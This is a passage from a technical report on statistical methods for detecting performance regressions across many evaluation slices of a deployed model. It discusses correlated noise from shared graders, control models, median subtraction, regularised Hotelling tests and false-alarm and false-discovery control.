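| CHAD | About 4,400 after 60 days and 9,200 after ten years | Slightly faster than in proportion |
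| ocd | Up to 3.2 million | Up to slightly faster than the square |

The figure for ocd is so high because ocd keeps a sum for every pair of slices at every assumed shift size, which with 10,000 slices is 3 billion numbers in the worst case. In practice, many of the CUSUMs were last at zero on the same day, so the software can share most of the sums. Moen timed the procedures on 10 to 1,000 streams, and for every procedure, including ocd, the time per observation grew roughly in proportion to the number of streams.

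Neither memory nor computing time is an obstacle to monitoring 400 slices daily. Even 3.2 million numbers fit in about 26 megabytes, and generating and grading 40,000 answers a day costs far more than any of these calculations. Computing time could matter for a provider that updates thousands of slices after every request.

### Probing only some of the slices each day

Since the answers are the main expense, a provider may want to probe only some slices each day. *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) studies this problem for sparse changes. The monitor can observe only q of K streams at each step, and must decide which streams to observe next and whether to raise an alarm.

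Halme and Koivunen describe several rules for choosing which streams to observe. One is to keep observing a stream until its CUSUM returns to zero, then move to the next. Another is to observe the L streams with the highest statistics and add a small constant to the statistics of the others at each step, so that every stream is eventually observed.

The first rule can save a lot of time. Suppose the provider can run 4,000 prompts a day instead of 40,000, or 100 in each of 40 slices. It tunes each CUSUM to detect a 5-point loss and accepts one false alarm per 100 days across all slices.

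With a fixed rotation, the provider checks each slice every ten days. A damaged slice needs about nine checks to trigger an alarm, so the average delay is about 86 days. If the provider instead keeps checking a slice until its CUSUM returns to zero, an undamaged slice takes 1.6 days on average, so a full round of the 400 slices takes about 16 days. When the monitor reaches a damaged slice, there is a 62% chance that the CUSUM stays above zero until the alarm. Otherwise, the slice isn't checked again until the next round.

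| Slices probed each day | Prompts per day | Average delay for a given damaged slice |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 40,000 | 12 days |
| 40, in fixed rotation | 4,000 | 86 days |
| 40, staying with suspicious slices | 4,000 | 27 days |

Returning to suspicious slices cuts the number of prompts by 90% but roughly doubles the delay. If four slices were damaged, all three plans would raise the first alarm sooner.

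The saving depends on the loss being large enough to keep the monitor on the damaged slice. If a slice loses only 1 point, a CUSUM tuned to 5 points returns to zero almost as quickly as in an undamaged slice, and the monitor moves on. Tuning the CUSUM to smaller losses would keep the monitor longer on every slice, damaged or not. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) calls this a fundamental dilemma, since concentrating on one place can compromise detection elsewhere. The paper also allows the monitor to observe a combination of streams in one step. A provider could similarly spread 100 prompts over ten slices and score them together.

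Many methods require some knowledge of the change in advance, such as its direction or minimum size. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) drops this requirement for the case where a single stream shifts by an unknown amount and the monitor can observe only one stream at a time. At each step, the monitor either explores other streams or keeps observing the one that looks most likely to have changed.

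Knowing how a system tends to fail can also help direct the probes. *Adaptive Partially-Observed Sequential Change Detection and Isolation* (2022) assumes a list of possible failure modes, each affecting the streams differently, and uses it to choose which streams to observe. If a provider knew that a certain fault usually damages the same 20 slices, a low score in one would be a reason to probe the other 19 next.

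## Does dependence between slices make a change easier or harder to detect?

Liu and colleagues first derived their detection limit for slices whose scores vary independently, and most simulations of monitoring procedures also assume independence. Scores from 400 slices of one model are rarely independent. If the grader is stricter than usual one day, all 400 fall together. This shared noise can make a regression in a few slices easier or harder to detect, depending mostly on whether the undamaged slices share it.

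### Where common noise comes from

Two slices have correlated noise if their scores tend to rise and fall together while the model stays the same. Several ordinary features of a monitor produce such correlation:

- Some prompts count towards more than one slice. If a provider tracks a total for Danish and a total for medical questions, each based on 2,000 prompts, the 100 Danish medical prompts belong to both. The two totals then have a correlation of 100/2,000, or 0.05.
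- Slices in different languages may use translations of the same questions. Suppose a model answers half the available questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, whatever the language. On a day when the random draw includes many hard questions, scores fall in every language. The correlation between any two languages is the variance due to difficulty divided by the total variance of an answer, 0.0225/0.16, or about 0.14.
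- A shared grader may be stricter on some days than on others. If a slice's own noise has a standard deviation of 4 points and the grader's strictness adds 1 point of noise to every slice, the correlation between slices is 1²/(1² + 4²), or 0.06. If the grader adds 4 points, it is 0.5.
- Slices may share servers. If a faulty machine handles more of the probe prompts on some days, scores fall in every slice that uses it.

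Correlated noise between slices is different from a tendency for the same update to affect them. Danish and Norwegian medical scores can vary independently from day to day, yet both fall when an update damages Nordic languages. A shared grader can make two slices' scores move together every day even if no update ever damages both. Knowing about both kinds of dependence helps a provider pool evidence across slices that tend to change together and remove noise that slices share.

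### How much signal the noise leaves

A monitor can combine all its slices into one number by giving each slice a weight. Let δ be the shift vector, which lists the change in each slice, and let w be the vector of weights. The covariance matrix Σ holds each slice's noise variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of slices elsewhere. A change moves the weighted sum by wᵀδ, and the sum's noise variance is wᵀΣw. The squared signal-to-noise ratio, (wᵀδ)²/(wᵀΣw), is largest when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. Its value is then

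signal = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

This is the most that any weighting could achieve, and a real monitor may achieve less because δ is unknown in practice. If each slice has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the signal is the sum of the squared shifts, which is 4d² for four slices that each shift by d.

Now suppose that every pair among the p slices has the same correlation ρ. Inverting the covariance matrix gives

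signal = [S₂ − ρ × S₁² / (1 + (p − 1)ρ)] / (1 − ρ),

where S₁ is the sum of the shifts and S₂ is the sum of their squares. With 400 slices, a correlation of 0.5 and four slices that each shift by d, the signal is [4 − 0.5 × 16/200.5] × d² / 0.5, or about 7.9d². The correlation has almost doubled it.

Each slice's noise now has two parts, one shared by all 400 slices and one specific to that slice, each with a variance of 0.5. Averaging the 396 undamaged slices gives the shared part almost exactly, because their individual noise averages out. Subtracting the shared part from a damaged slice halves that slice's noise variance and leaves the shift intact.

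Subtracting slices to cancel the noise doesn't work if only the four damaged slices share it. The undamaged slices don't contain the common noise, and subtracting one damaged slice from another also removes the loss. The monitor can do no better than average the four damaged slices. Their average shifts by d and has a noise variance of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, so the signal is d²/0.625 = 1.6d².

A drop in all 400 slices has the same problem on a larger scale. With independent noise, the 400 slices together give a signal of 400d². With a correlation of 0.5, their average has a noise variance of 0.5 + 0.5/400, so the signal is only about 2d². The provider gains little from monitoring 400 slices instead of two or three, because a uniform drop looks the same as the grader scoring more strictly that day.

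| Slices that shift by d | Slices that share noise, with correlation 0.5 | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 4d² |
| Four | All 400 | 7.9d² |
| Four | The four and 16 others | 6.5d² |
| Four | Only the four | 1.6d² |
| All 400 | None | 400d² |
| All 400 | All 400 | 2.0d² |

In the running example, the lower bound on the average detection delay for four known damaged slices is 2.7 days with independent noise. It falls to 1.4 days if all 400 slices share the noise, and rises to 6.8 days if only the four damaged slices share it.

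A few undamaged slices can be enough to offset the effect of shared noise. If the four damaged slices share their noise with three undamaged ones, the signal is 4d², the same as with independent noise. With 16 undamaged ones, it is 6.5d². The second case could occur if medical questions are translated into 20 languages and an update damages only the four Nordic ones.

Detection also depends on the direction of the shifts. If two of the four slices improve by d and the other two get worse by d, S₁ is zero, and the signal is 8d² even when only those four share the noise. Shared noise would move all four the same way, so opposite shifts are easier to distinguish from it.

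All these figures hold each slice's total noise fixed, so a higher correlation means the slice has less noise of its own. This comparison suits translated questions, where slices share noise but the total variance stays the same. An inconsistent grader, however, adds to the noise each slice already had. If it adds 4 points of common noise to a slice's own 4 points, removing the common noise only restores roughly the original signal. Making a grader less consistent therefore wouldn't help a provider detect more regressions.

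The added noise makes a change harder to detect if the provider ignores it. For a chart of one slice, the total standard deviation rises from 4 points to 5.7, which halves the squared signal-to-noise ratio. The effect on the overall average is larger. With independent slices, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so a 1-point drop in every slice is five standard deviations. If the grader adds common noise with a standard deviation of just 1 point, the average's standard deviation rises to 1.02 points. The same drop is then less than one standard deviation and takes 26 times as many days to detect.

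### Detection limits with common noise

The signal formula assumes that someone already knows which slices changed. Liu and colleagues also worked out what correlation does when nobody knows. For changes that may affect every slice, they found the minimum detectable strength for any covariance matrix Σ, up to a constant factor. It is the larger of

‖Σ‖_F × √L and ‖Σ‖_op × L,

where L is again log log(8n). The Frobenius norm ‖Σ‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of Σ. The operator norm ‖Σ‖_op is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the slices can have when the squared weights add up to 1.

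For 400 independent slices and a 60-day record, this gives the earlier dense figure of 27. If every pair of slices has a correlation of 0.1, the figure rises to about 74, and at 0.5 it rises to about 365, more than 13 times the original. A test that reaches the limit needs only the two norms and the sum of the variances, not the whole covariance matrix.

Those three numbers are harder to estimate when the data may contain a change. Liu and colleagues split the record into three equal parts, estimate each number in every part and take the median. If the record contains only one change, at least two of the parts are free of it. But their guarantee for an arbitrary covariance matrix requires the number of days to be at least on the order of the square of the number of slices, which is about 160,000 days for 400 slices. A less demanding condition applies when no combination of slices is much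 noisier than the rest, but not when all 400 slices share strong noise.

For sparse changes, dependence has the opposite effect and makes detection easier. When every pair of slices has correlation γ, the minimum detectable strength is 1 − γ times the limit for independent slices, again up to a constant. For a change in four of 400 slices, a correlation of 0.5 therefore lowers the minimum from about 19 to about 10, which matches the near-doubling of the signal from 4d² to 7.9d².

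### Subtracting the median

The test that Liu and colleagues propose for this setting removes the common noise by subtracting a median. It starts, like their original test, by comparing the first t days of the record with the last t, which gives one value of Y per slice. It then does the following:

1. It finds the median of the 400 values and subtracts it from each one.
2. It divides the results by √(1 − γ), the standard deviation of each slice's own noise.
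3. It applies the original test's threshold and sum of squares to the results.

Suppose seven slices differ from their usual scores by −3, −4, −2, −9, −3, −1 and −4 points. Every score has fallen, which suggests that the grader was stricter than usual. Subtracting the median of −3 leaves 0, −1, 1, −6, 0, 2 and −1, and the fourth slice stands out.

The median suits this task because a few damaged slices barely move it, however large their losses. If four of 400 slices collapse completely, the median shifts by only about 0.01 standard deviations of a slice's own noise, whereas a mean would shift in proportion to the losses. With 400 slices, the median also has a random error of about 0.06 standard deviations. The test allows for this by using, for each slice, the smallest contribution consistent with a small error in the median.

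The proof that this test reaches the limit requires s to be at most (pL)^(1/5). For 400 slices, this is 3.7 with a 60-day record and 3.8 with a year of data, so four damaged slices fall just outside the condition. With 10,000 slices, the condition allows up to seven damaged slices. The lower bound holds for up to 23 damaged slices among 400, so no test can do better than the limit in that range. The proof does not establish whether subtracting the median does as well with four to 23 damaged slices. It would be surprising if the test suddenly failed at four, and a provider could check this by simulation.

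The test also requires an estimate of the correlation. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from the trace of the covariance matrix, but the expression they print is the sum of all the matrix's entries. The trace can't be used to estimate the correlation, because it is 400 here whatever the correlation is. The sum does work, because it equals the variance of the total score over all slices, which the provider can measure directly. After 60 days, the estimate of this variance has a standard error of about 18%, so a correlation of 0.5 would be estimated at roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

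Subtracting the median removes a uniform drop completely. If more than half the slices lose 5 points, the median falls by nearly that amount, and the undamaged slices appear to have improved. A provider that subtracts the median therefore needs another way to detect broad losses.

The method also assumes that the noise affects every slice equally. In a real monitor, the grader might affect all slices, translated questions might link languages within a task, and servers might link slices in another pattern. Liu and colleagues call a limit for sparse changes with a general covariance matrix "hard to obtain". Their proof for dense changes converts the slices into uncorrelated combinations, but this can spread a change in four slices across all 400 combinations, so the change is no longer sparse.

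### Modelling a general pattern of correlation

The general limit is unknown, but Tveten, Eckley and Fearnhead (2021) developed a practical method for sensors on a subsea pump in *Scalable changepoint and anomaly detection in cross-correlated data with an application*. It searches a complete record for periods when the averages of some streams depart from their baseline and later return. A variant looks for lasting changes, which are closer to a regression after an update.

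For each period and each set of streams, the method calculates how much the fit improves if those streams can have a new average during that period. The calculation uses the inverse covariance matrix, so it accounts for the values of the other streams at the time. The method then subtracts a penalty, because allowing more streams to change always improves the fit. With the default settings for 400 slices and 60 days, the penalty is about 8 plus 12 for each changed slice, up to a maximum of 489. A change in more than 40 slices reaches this maximum, and the method treats it as dense.

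With 400 slices, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of changed slices, too many to try. Tveten and colleagues simplify the fit by assuming that each slice has direct links only to a few neighbours in some ordering. Two slices have no direct link if they are independent once the values of all the others are known. With links to r neighbours on each side, the computation grows in proportion to the number of slices times 2^r. The simplified fit can only underestimate the evidence for a change, so it can miss changes but doesn't add false alarms.

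Tveten and colleagues illustrated the benefit of accounting for correlation with ten simulated streams, where every pair had a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 observations contained three changes, which affected one stream, two streams and all ten. A version of the method that ignored the correlation missed the changes in one and two streams. Both versions were tuned to a 5% chance of a false alarm, which required a stricter threshold for the version that ignored the correlation.

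In their larger simulations with 100 streams, modelling the correlation increased detection power when a single stream changed, and the gain grew with the strength of the correlation. It helped even when the correlation was modelled inaccurately. In one set of tests, all 100 streams were equally correlated, but the method assumed direct links only between immediate neighbours in the ordering. It still detected changes in one stream much more often than a method that assumed independence.

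Modelling the correlation made almost no difference when every pair had a correlation below 0.2. For translated questions with a correlation of 0.14, a provider could therefore probably ignore the dependence when choosing a method, though it would still have to set the alarm threshold correctly.

Another set of simulations had three separate changes, affecting 1, 10 and 30 of the 100 streams. The table shows how accurately each method separated normal observations from changed ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The full method again assumed the wrong pattern of links, with four neighbours on each side. The whitening method transforms the data into uncorrelated combinations before looking for changes.

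| Streams that share noise | Strength of dependence | Full method | Whitening first | Ignoring correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Near neighbours | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Every pair | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Every pair | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Whitening performs best when every pair of streams is correlated, but each whitened series mixes many streams, so an alarm no longer shows which slices changed. The full method does identify the changed streams, but it tends to include too many. If the list is important, Tveten and colleagues advise a second pass that allows only sparse changes.

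In some cases, modelling the correlation made detection worse. When streams shared noise mainly with their neighbours and ten adjacent streams shifted by the same amount, the method that assumed independence had more power than the one that modelled the correlation, even when the latter was given the true covariance matrix. Tveten and colleagues explain that such a change resembles the normal behaviour of positively correlated streams. Similarly, the signal falls to 1.6d² when four damaged slices share noise only with one another. A regression in four related languages could well have this form.

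### Changes that resemble the common noise

A method can do better by ignoring a covariance matrix it could have used, because the shift vector is unknown and the monitor has to search in every direction at once. A direction here is a set of weights on the slices. With 400 slices and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the direction that weights all slices equally has a noise variance of 200.5, while every other independent direction has a variance of 0.5.

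The table compares two simple tests on one day's shifts. The first adds up the squared scores of the 400 slices. The second divides each direction by its noise, which makes all directions equally noisy, and then adds up the squares. For each test, the table gives the amount a change adds to the total, divided by the total's standard deviation when nothing has changed.

| Slices that shift by d | Plain squares | Squares after dividing by the noise |
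|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.014d² | 0.28d² |
| All 400 | 1.4d² | 0.07d² |

Dividing by the noise makes the test about 20 times better than the plain total at detecting a shift in four slices, but about 20 times worse at detecting a uniform shift. A shift in four slices lies almost entirely in the directions with little noise, so dividing makes it stand out. A uniform shift lies entirely in the noisiest direction, so dividing shrinks it to 2d², which then has to be detected against the noise from 399 other directions. The noisiest direction dominates the plain total, so that test works almost like monitoring the average.

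The test that divides by the noise is a form of Hotelling's T², a classical test for a difference between two sets of averages. A provider has to estimate the covariance matrix, and the estimate has no inverse when there are fewer days than slices. Ridge regularisation makes it invertible by adding a constant λ to every variance. *Adaptable High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Ridge Regularization* (Li and Xu, 2026) applies this method to change-point detection. A small λ divides out most of the estimated noise in each direction, while a very large λ gives the same result as plain squares.

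Li and Xu calculated how λ affects power for shifts that align more or less closely with the noisiest directions. A small or moderate λ generally worked best when the alignment was weak, and plain squares usually worked best when it was strong. A moderate λ had the largest advantage over plain squares when a few directions were much noisier than the rest, as they are with a shared grader.

The alignment of a future regression is unknown, so Li and Xu run the test with a small, a moderate and a large λ and take the largest standardised result. *Cauchy Aggregation of Ridge-Regularized Hotelling Tests for High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection* (Zhao, Zhou and Feng, 2026) instead combines the p-values from several values of λ. It converts each p-value P into tan(π(1/2 − P)), averages the results and converts the average back into a p-value. For a small P, the converted value is about 1/(πP),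 so the smallest p-value dominates the average. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.6 combine to about 0.003. In simulations, the combined test had nearly as much power as the best single λ that kept false alarms under control.

In *Elliptical Regularized Hotelling Tests for High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection*, Song, Wen and Feng (2026) suggest that a test that doesn't adjust for the noise may lose efficiency on aligned changes, the opposite of what Li and Xu calculated. Their simulations don't settle the question, because the shifts were either random or equal in every stream, and the noisy directions were unrelated to either. Adjusting for the noise helped a great deal with these unaligned shifts. With 100 streams, 200 observations and very unequal noise, the regularised Hotelling test misdated an equal shift by 1.1% of the record on average, compared with 7.8% and 16.8% for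 two tests without the adjustment.

Song and colleagues also developed a version for heavy-tailed noise. It compares spatial medians, which are less sensitive to extreme observations than averages are. With one kind of heavy-tailed noise, it misdated the same type of change by 2.3% of the record, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary regularised test. This version might be more useful for scores such as response length or cost than for accuracy.

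These tests are designed for dense changes, so they would complement a sparse procedure. Their theory also doesn't fully cover noise shared across slices. Zhao et al. and Song et al. both assume that the variance in the noisiest direction stays bounded as the number of streams grows. If all slices share a grader, that variance grows in proportion to the number of slices.

### Measuring common noise with a control model

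Statistical adjustment can't distinguish a uniform drop in performance from a stricter grader when both lower every score by the same amount. A provider can distinguish them by also testing an unchanged control model, such as the old version. Both models get the same prompts and the same grader, as in the paired comparison of two versions, so hard questions and strict grading cancel out of the difference between their scores.

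The live score in a slice can be written as the sum of the shift, the common noise and the slice's own noise. The control's score has the same common noise and separate noise of its own. Subtracting the control's score from the live score removes the common noise but leaves the own noise from both models. With a correlation of 0.5, the own noise has a variance of 0.5 in each model, so the difference has a variance of 1.

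| Slices that shift by d | Slices that share noise | Signal from the live model alone | Signal from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | None | 4d² | 2d² |
| Four | All 400 | 7.9d² | 4d² |
| Four | Only the four | 1.6d² | 4d² |
| All 400 | All 400 | 2.0d² | 400d² |

The control helps most when the undamaged slices are no help. It raises the signal of a uniform drop 200-fold and more than doubles the signal when only the damaged slices share noise. In the other two rows, subtracting the control slice by slice makes detection worse, because it adds noise and removes nothing beyond what the other slices could.

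When all slices share the same noise, the provider can instead subtract the control's average over all 400 slices. Averaging nearly removes the control's own noise, which brings the signal for four damaged slices back to about 8d². The provider could also probe the control with fewer prompts. In the example with 1 point of grader noise, a 1-point drop everywhere was less than one standard deviation of the average. With a full control, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so the drop is about 3.5 standard deviations. With a tenth as many control prompts, the drop is about 1.5 standard deviations.

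Subtracting the whole control score can also add noise when the correlation is low. At a correlation of 0.2, the difference has a variance of 1.6, compared with 1 for the live score alone. The provider can instead use past data to estimate how much the live score changes per unit change in the control score, and subtract only that fraction of the control score. Here the best fraction is 0.2, which leaves a variance of 0.96. With the correct fraction, a control never adds noise, though at low correlations it removes very little.

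Tveten and colleagues prepared their pump data in a similar way. The pump's temperatures and pressures depend on what it is pumping, so the researchers used regression to predict those readings from operating conditions such as the flow rate, then looked for changes in the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The five resulting streams were still strongly correlated (0.89 for one pair), so the researchers needed to model the remaining dependence even after removing known influences.

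Engineers had identified four periods of poor operation. When Tveten and colleagues tuned their method to report four periods, three fell within those the engineers had identified. The method missed a short period that was barely visible in the data. The fourth reported period matched no known fault, and may have been either an unrecorded fault or conditions that the regression predicted badly. A control model leaves a similar ambiguity if a change to the grader or the servers affects it differently from the live model.

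## What does dependence between slices do to false alarms?

A monitor raises a false alarm when chance alone pushes its statistic over the threshold. Dependence between slices makes many of them stray from their usual scores on the same day. A threshold designed for independent slices then produces many more false alarms than intended with some statistics and fewer with others. Dependence from one day to the next can distort the false alarm rate even more.

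### The sum of squares and the largest score

Suppose a provider compares 400 slices before and after an update, divides each difference by its standard error, and sums the squares. If nothing has changed and the slices vary independently, the total averages 400 with a standard deviation of about 28. A threshold of 448 then gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons.

Correlation leaves the average at 400 but changes the standard deviation to √2 × ‖Σ‖_F, where ‖Σ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. Liu and colleagues give its value when every pair of p slices has correlation γ:

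‖Σ‖_F² = (1 − γ²)p + γ²p².

With 400 slices and a correlation of 0.1, this is 396 + 1,600 = 1,996, so the standard deviation is about 63, or 2.2 times the original. Such a small correlation has this effect because it applies to nearly 80,000 pairs of slices. The total now exceeds 448 in about 16% of comparisons.

A Bonferroni test on the largest score doesn't have this problem. Under any dependence between the slices, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, and the test keeps that sum at 5%.

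| Correlation between every pair | False alarms, sum of squares | False alarms, largest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.0% |

The last column falls because false alarms increasingly coincide. The 400 separate charts that average four false alarms a day show the same effect. With a correlation of 0.5, they still average four a day, but about 62% of days have none and the rest average ten or eleven. If the slices are independent, fewer than 2% of days have none.

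The Bonferroni threshold is therefore stricter than it needs to be. Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, showed that with many equally correlated normal scores, a test meant to have error rate α has a true rate of at most α(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) proves that the rate tends to zero as the number of tests grows, but *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* (2021) estimates that coming close to zero takes around 100 million tests. With 400 slices, a provider that knew the correlation was 0.5 could lower the threshold only modestly, from 3.66 standard errors to about 3.35.

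### Higher criticism

Higher criticism measures the excess of small p-values in standard deviations, which are calculated as if the slices were independent. Of 400 undamaged slices, 20 on average have a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the formula uses a standard deviation of 4.4. If every pair of slices has a correlation of 0.1, the true standard deviation is about 14.6, so the formula counts an ordinary fluctuation of that size as more than three standard deviations.

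The usual threshold comes from a limit theorem for independent scores, quoted in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (Qiu, 2025). For 400 slices and a 5% error rate, the threshold is about 2.9. If the slices' scores have a correlation of 0.1, the standardized count of p-values below 0.05 is alone enough to exceed this threshold in about 16% of comparisons.

The same correlation has less effect at smaller cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.001, it raises the standard deviation of the count only from 0.63 to 0.83. A provider looking for sparse changes could therefore ignore the larger p-values. Qiu's analysis suggests that leaving out the larger cut-offs only slightly reduces power for moderately sparse changes, whereas leaving out the smallest ones severely reduces it for very sparse changes.

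Strong dependence also reduces the effective number of slices. Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, studied noise that is nearly identical in neighbouring streams, where higher criticism behaves as if only one stream from each large block counted. If 20 medical slices share almost all their noise, one unlucky day produces 20 small p-values. Hall and Jin conclude that the largest score is less sensitive than higher criticism when the noise is independent, but more robust to dependence. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) reports that the largest score has similar power in many realistic settings, which makes it a reasonable default for a provider that doesn't know its correlations.

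Qiu calls the behaviour of higher criticism under dependence "largely an open question" and derives a threshold for one case, where dependence between streams fades with distance along some ordering. Noise from a grader that scores every slice doesn't fade this way.

The Cauchy combination is another option. The smallest p-values mostly determine its result, so dependence among the rest matters less. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) shows that, asymptotically, a version based on the Pareto distribution keeps its error rate under a broad class of dependence structures, and no other test of the same general type does so for the whole class.

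### Dependence from one day to the next

The Bonferroni test controls false alarms under any dependence between slices, as long as each slice's p-value is correct. If a grader's strictness drifts over several weeks, one day's noise resembles the next day's, and p-values that assume independent days are too small.

Suppose the noise in each slice has a correlation of r = 0.1 with the previous day's noise, 0.01 with the noise two days before, and so on. An average over many days then has (1 + r)/(1 − r) = 1.22 times the variance it would have if the days were independent. This raises the standard error in a single slice by only about 11%, but the sum of squares across 400 slices now averages 489 instead of 400 and exceeds the threshold of 448 in about 88% of comparisons. The Bonferroni test raises a false alarm in about 17% of them. With r = 0.05, the rates are still about 43% and 9%.

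The rise of 89 in the average is the extra term B × p in Liu and colleagues' detection limit, where B is 2r/(1 − r), or 0.22 in this example. Dependence over time shifts the average of the total in proportion to the number of slices, while dependence between slices widens the spread around that average.

*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of two existing tests that assume independence over time. The simulations used 250 or 500 streams of 400 or 800 observations each and a target false-alarm rate of 5%. With independent observations, the tests raised false alarms in 3.4% to 8.8% of runs. When each observation also depended on the noise in the previous two, both tests raised a false alarm in every run.

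The repair uses the long-run variance, which is the variance of one day's score plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later days' scores. This is hard to estimate because a regression shifts all later scores, which inflates an ordinary estimate just as slow noise would, and the inflated estimate hides the regression. Wang and colleagues instead use weighted differences between scores several days apart. A constant level cancels out of these differences, so a change-point affects only those that span it. The method needs a record more than six times as long as its longest time lag, which limits the lag to nine days in a 60-day record.

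For the sum of squares, they also estimate how much dependence over time adds to the average total, and subtract that amount. They combine this test with one based on the largest score, to cover both dense and sparse changes. In the same simulations, their six procedures had false-alarm rates between 2.0% and 8.4%. Unlike the earlier version in *Adaptive Change Point Inference for High Dimensional Time Series with Temporal Dependence* (Wang, Liu and Feng, 2025), the 2026 version doesn't require every stream to follow the same pattern of dependence over time.

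Both versions analyse complete records, so a provider couldn't just rerun them every morning at the same threshold. Both also assume that no combination of streams is much noisier than the rest, which fails if a grader that scores every slice adds strong noise.

### Setting the threshold from quiet periods

A provider whose slices break these assumptions can set the threshold from its own data. For example, it can run the monitor over old scores from a period without an update, note how often the monitor raises an alarm, and adjust the threshold. This keeps every kind of dependence that was present in that period.

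Replaying takes a lot of history, because if the wait for a false alarm is roughly exponential, a replay of T days with no false alarms shows with 95% confidence only that the average run length is at least T/3 days.

| Average run length to confirm | Days of replay without an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 300 |
| 1,000 days | 3,000 (8 years) |
| 5,000 days | 15,000 (41 years) |

Estimating the run length to within about 20% takes about 25 false alarms, or 2,500 days for a run length of 100 days. Few models stay unchanged for even 300 days, and a period without a release may still contain a server fault. A provider that monitors the difference between its live model and a control can compare two copies of the control instead, which gives a record with no regressions even if the live model has regressed.

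Resampling makes it possible to estimate an alarm threshold from a short record. Zhao and Feng (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions*, shuffle the order of the observations many times while keeping all the streams' values from one time together. A monitor would do this by shuffling whole days. If a strict grader lowered all 400 scores on a Tuesday, those low scores stay together when that day is moved. Shuffling each slice separately would destroy this correlation and give the threshold for independent slices. In the sum-of-squares example with a correlation of 0.1, that threshold is 448, but the correct one is about 520.

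After each shuffle, Zhao and Feng recompute the whole test. The p-value is the share of orderings, including the original, that give a result at least as large as the original's, so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001. Zhao and Feng prefer this to thresholds from limit theorems, which noticeably missed the intended error rate at moderate sample sizes.

The method requires every ordering of the days to be equally likely when nothing has changed, which isn't true if scores depend on each other over time. A provider can instead resample blocks of consecutive days, such as whole weeks if scores follow a weekly pattern, but a 60-day record contains only eight full weeks.

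Resampling also can't produce a kind of day that the record lacks. Suppose a grader outage disturbs all slices about once a year. A 60-day record has a 15% chance of including one. If such an outage triggers an alarm, the true average run length is at most about a year, even if resampling gave an estimate of 5,000 days.

Researchers avoid these problems by simulating the noise. To set thresholds for an average run length of 1,000, Dandapanthula and Ramdas used 400 or 800 simulated runs without a change, and 750 or 1,500 more to check the result. Eight hundred runs of 1,000 days would be about 2,200 years of daily monitoring. A provider needs a model of its own noise to run such simulations, and the accuracy of the threshold depends on the accuracy of that model.

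### Why a long run length doesn't protect the list of slices

A target for average run length constrains only the mean time to a false alarm. In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026), Ramdas points out that a procedure can meet the target by combining many early false alarms with a few very long waits. For example, a monitor that has a 10% chance of a false alarm on its first day, and otherwise runs for 1,111 days before one, has an average run length of 1,000 days.

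The list of reported slices needs a separate guarantee. When the date of an update is known and the provider tests once, on a fixed day, the standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. It ranks the K slices by p-value, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q × r/K, and reports the first r slices. With independent slices, the false discovery rate is at most q. *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal* (Das and Bhandari, 2020) reports simulations with equally correlated scores in which the rate was well below q. But the false discovery rate is an average over many tests, and positive correlation can still occasionally produce a long list of false discoveries.

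Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that when a monitor waits for an alarm before reporting, any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of one. Even if no slice ever changes, a finite average run length means that an alarm will eventually sound, and every slice the provider reports at that moment is a false discovery. Raising the average run length from 100 days to 10,000 delays the report but doesn't make it more accurate.

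In their simulations, they monitored 100 unchanged streams for up to 400 observations with a procedure by Gandy and Lau, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule to CUSUMs. The false discovery rate was about 5% at fixed times, as intended, but 91% at the first alarm, because the 5% risk at any given time accumulates over 400 observations.

### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas therefore allow the error to grow with the length of monitoring. They define error over patience as the largest possible value of

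(false discovery rate when the provider stops) / (expected time until it stops),

over all patterns of change and all stopping rules with a finite expected time. A stopping rule can use any data seen so far, for example by stopping at the first alarm or once three slices look bad.

If this ratio is at most α, the false discovery rate is at most α × B for any rule that stops within B days on average. A provider that accepts a 10% false discovery rate and monitors each release for up to 100 days would choose α = 0.001. This choice also guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, or 1,000 days. The bound is useless for a monitor that runs for 1,000 days or more, because α × B is then at least 100%.

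The procedure keeps one e-detector for each slice. An e-detector is a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value, whenever the provider stops, is at most the expected number of days so far, as long as the slice hasn't changed. One example is

M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) × L_t, starting from M_0 = 0,

where L_t is the likelihood ratio for the day's score. For a fall of δ standard deviations, L_t = exp(δx_t − δ²/2). In an undamaged slice L_t averages 1, so the expected value of M_t grows by one a day. In the running example, δ is 1.25. A day at the usual level multiplies the statistic by 0.46, while a typical day after the regression multiplies it by 2.18.

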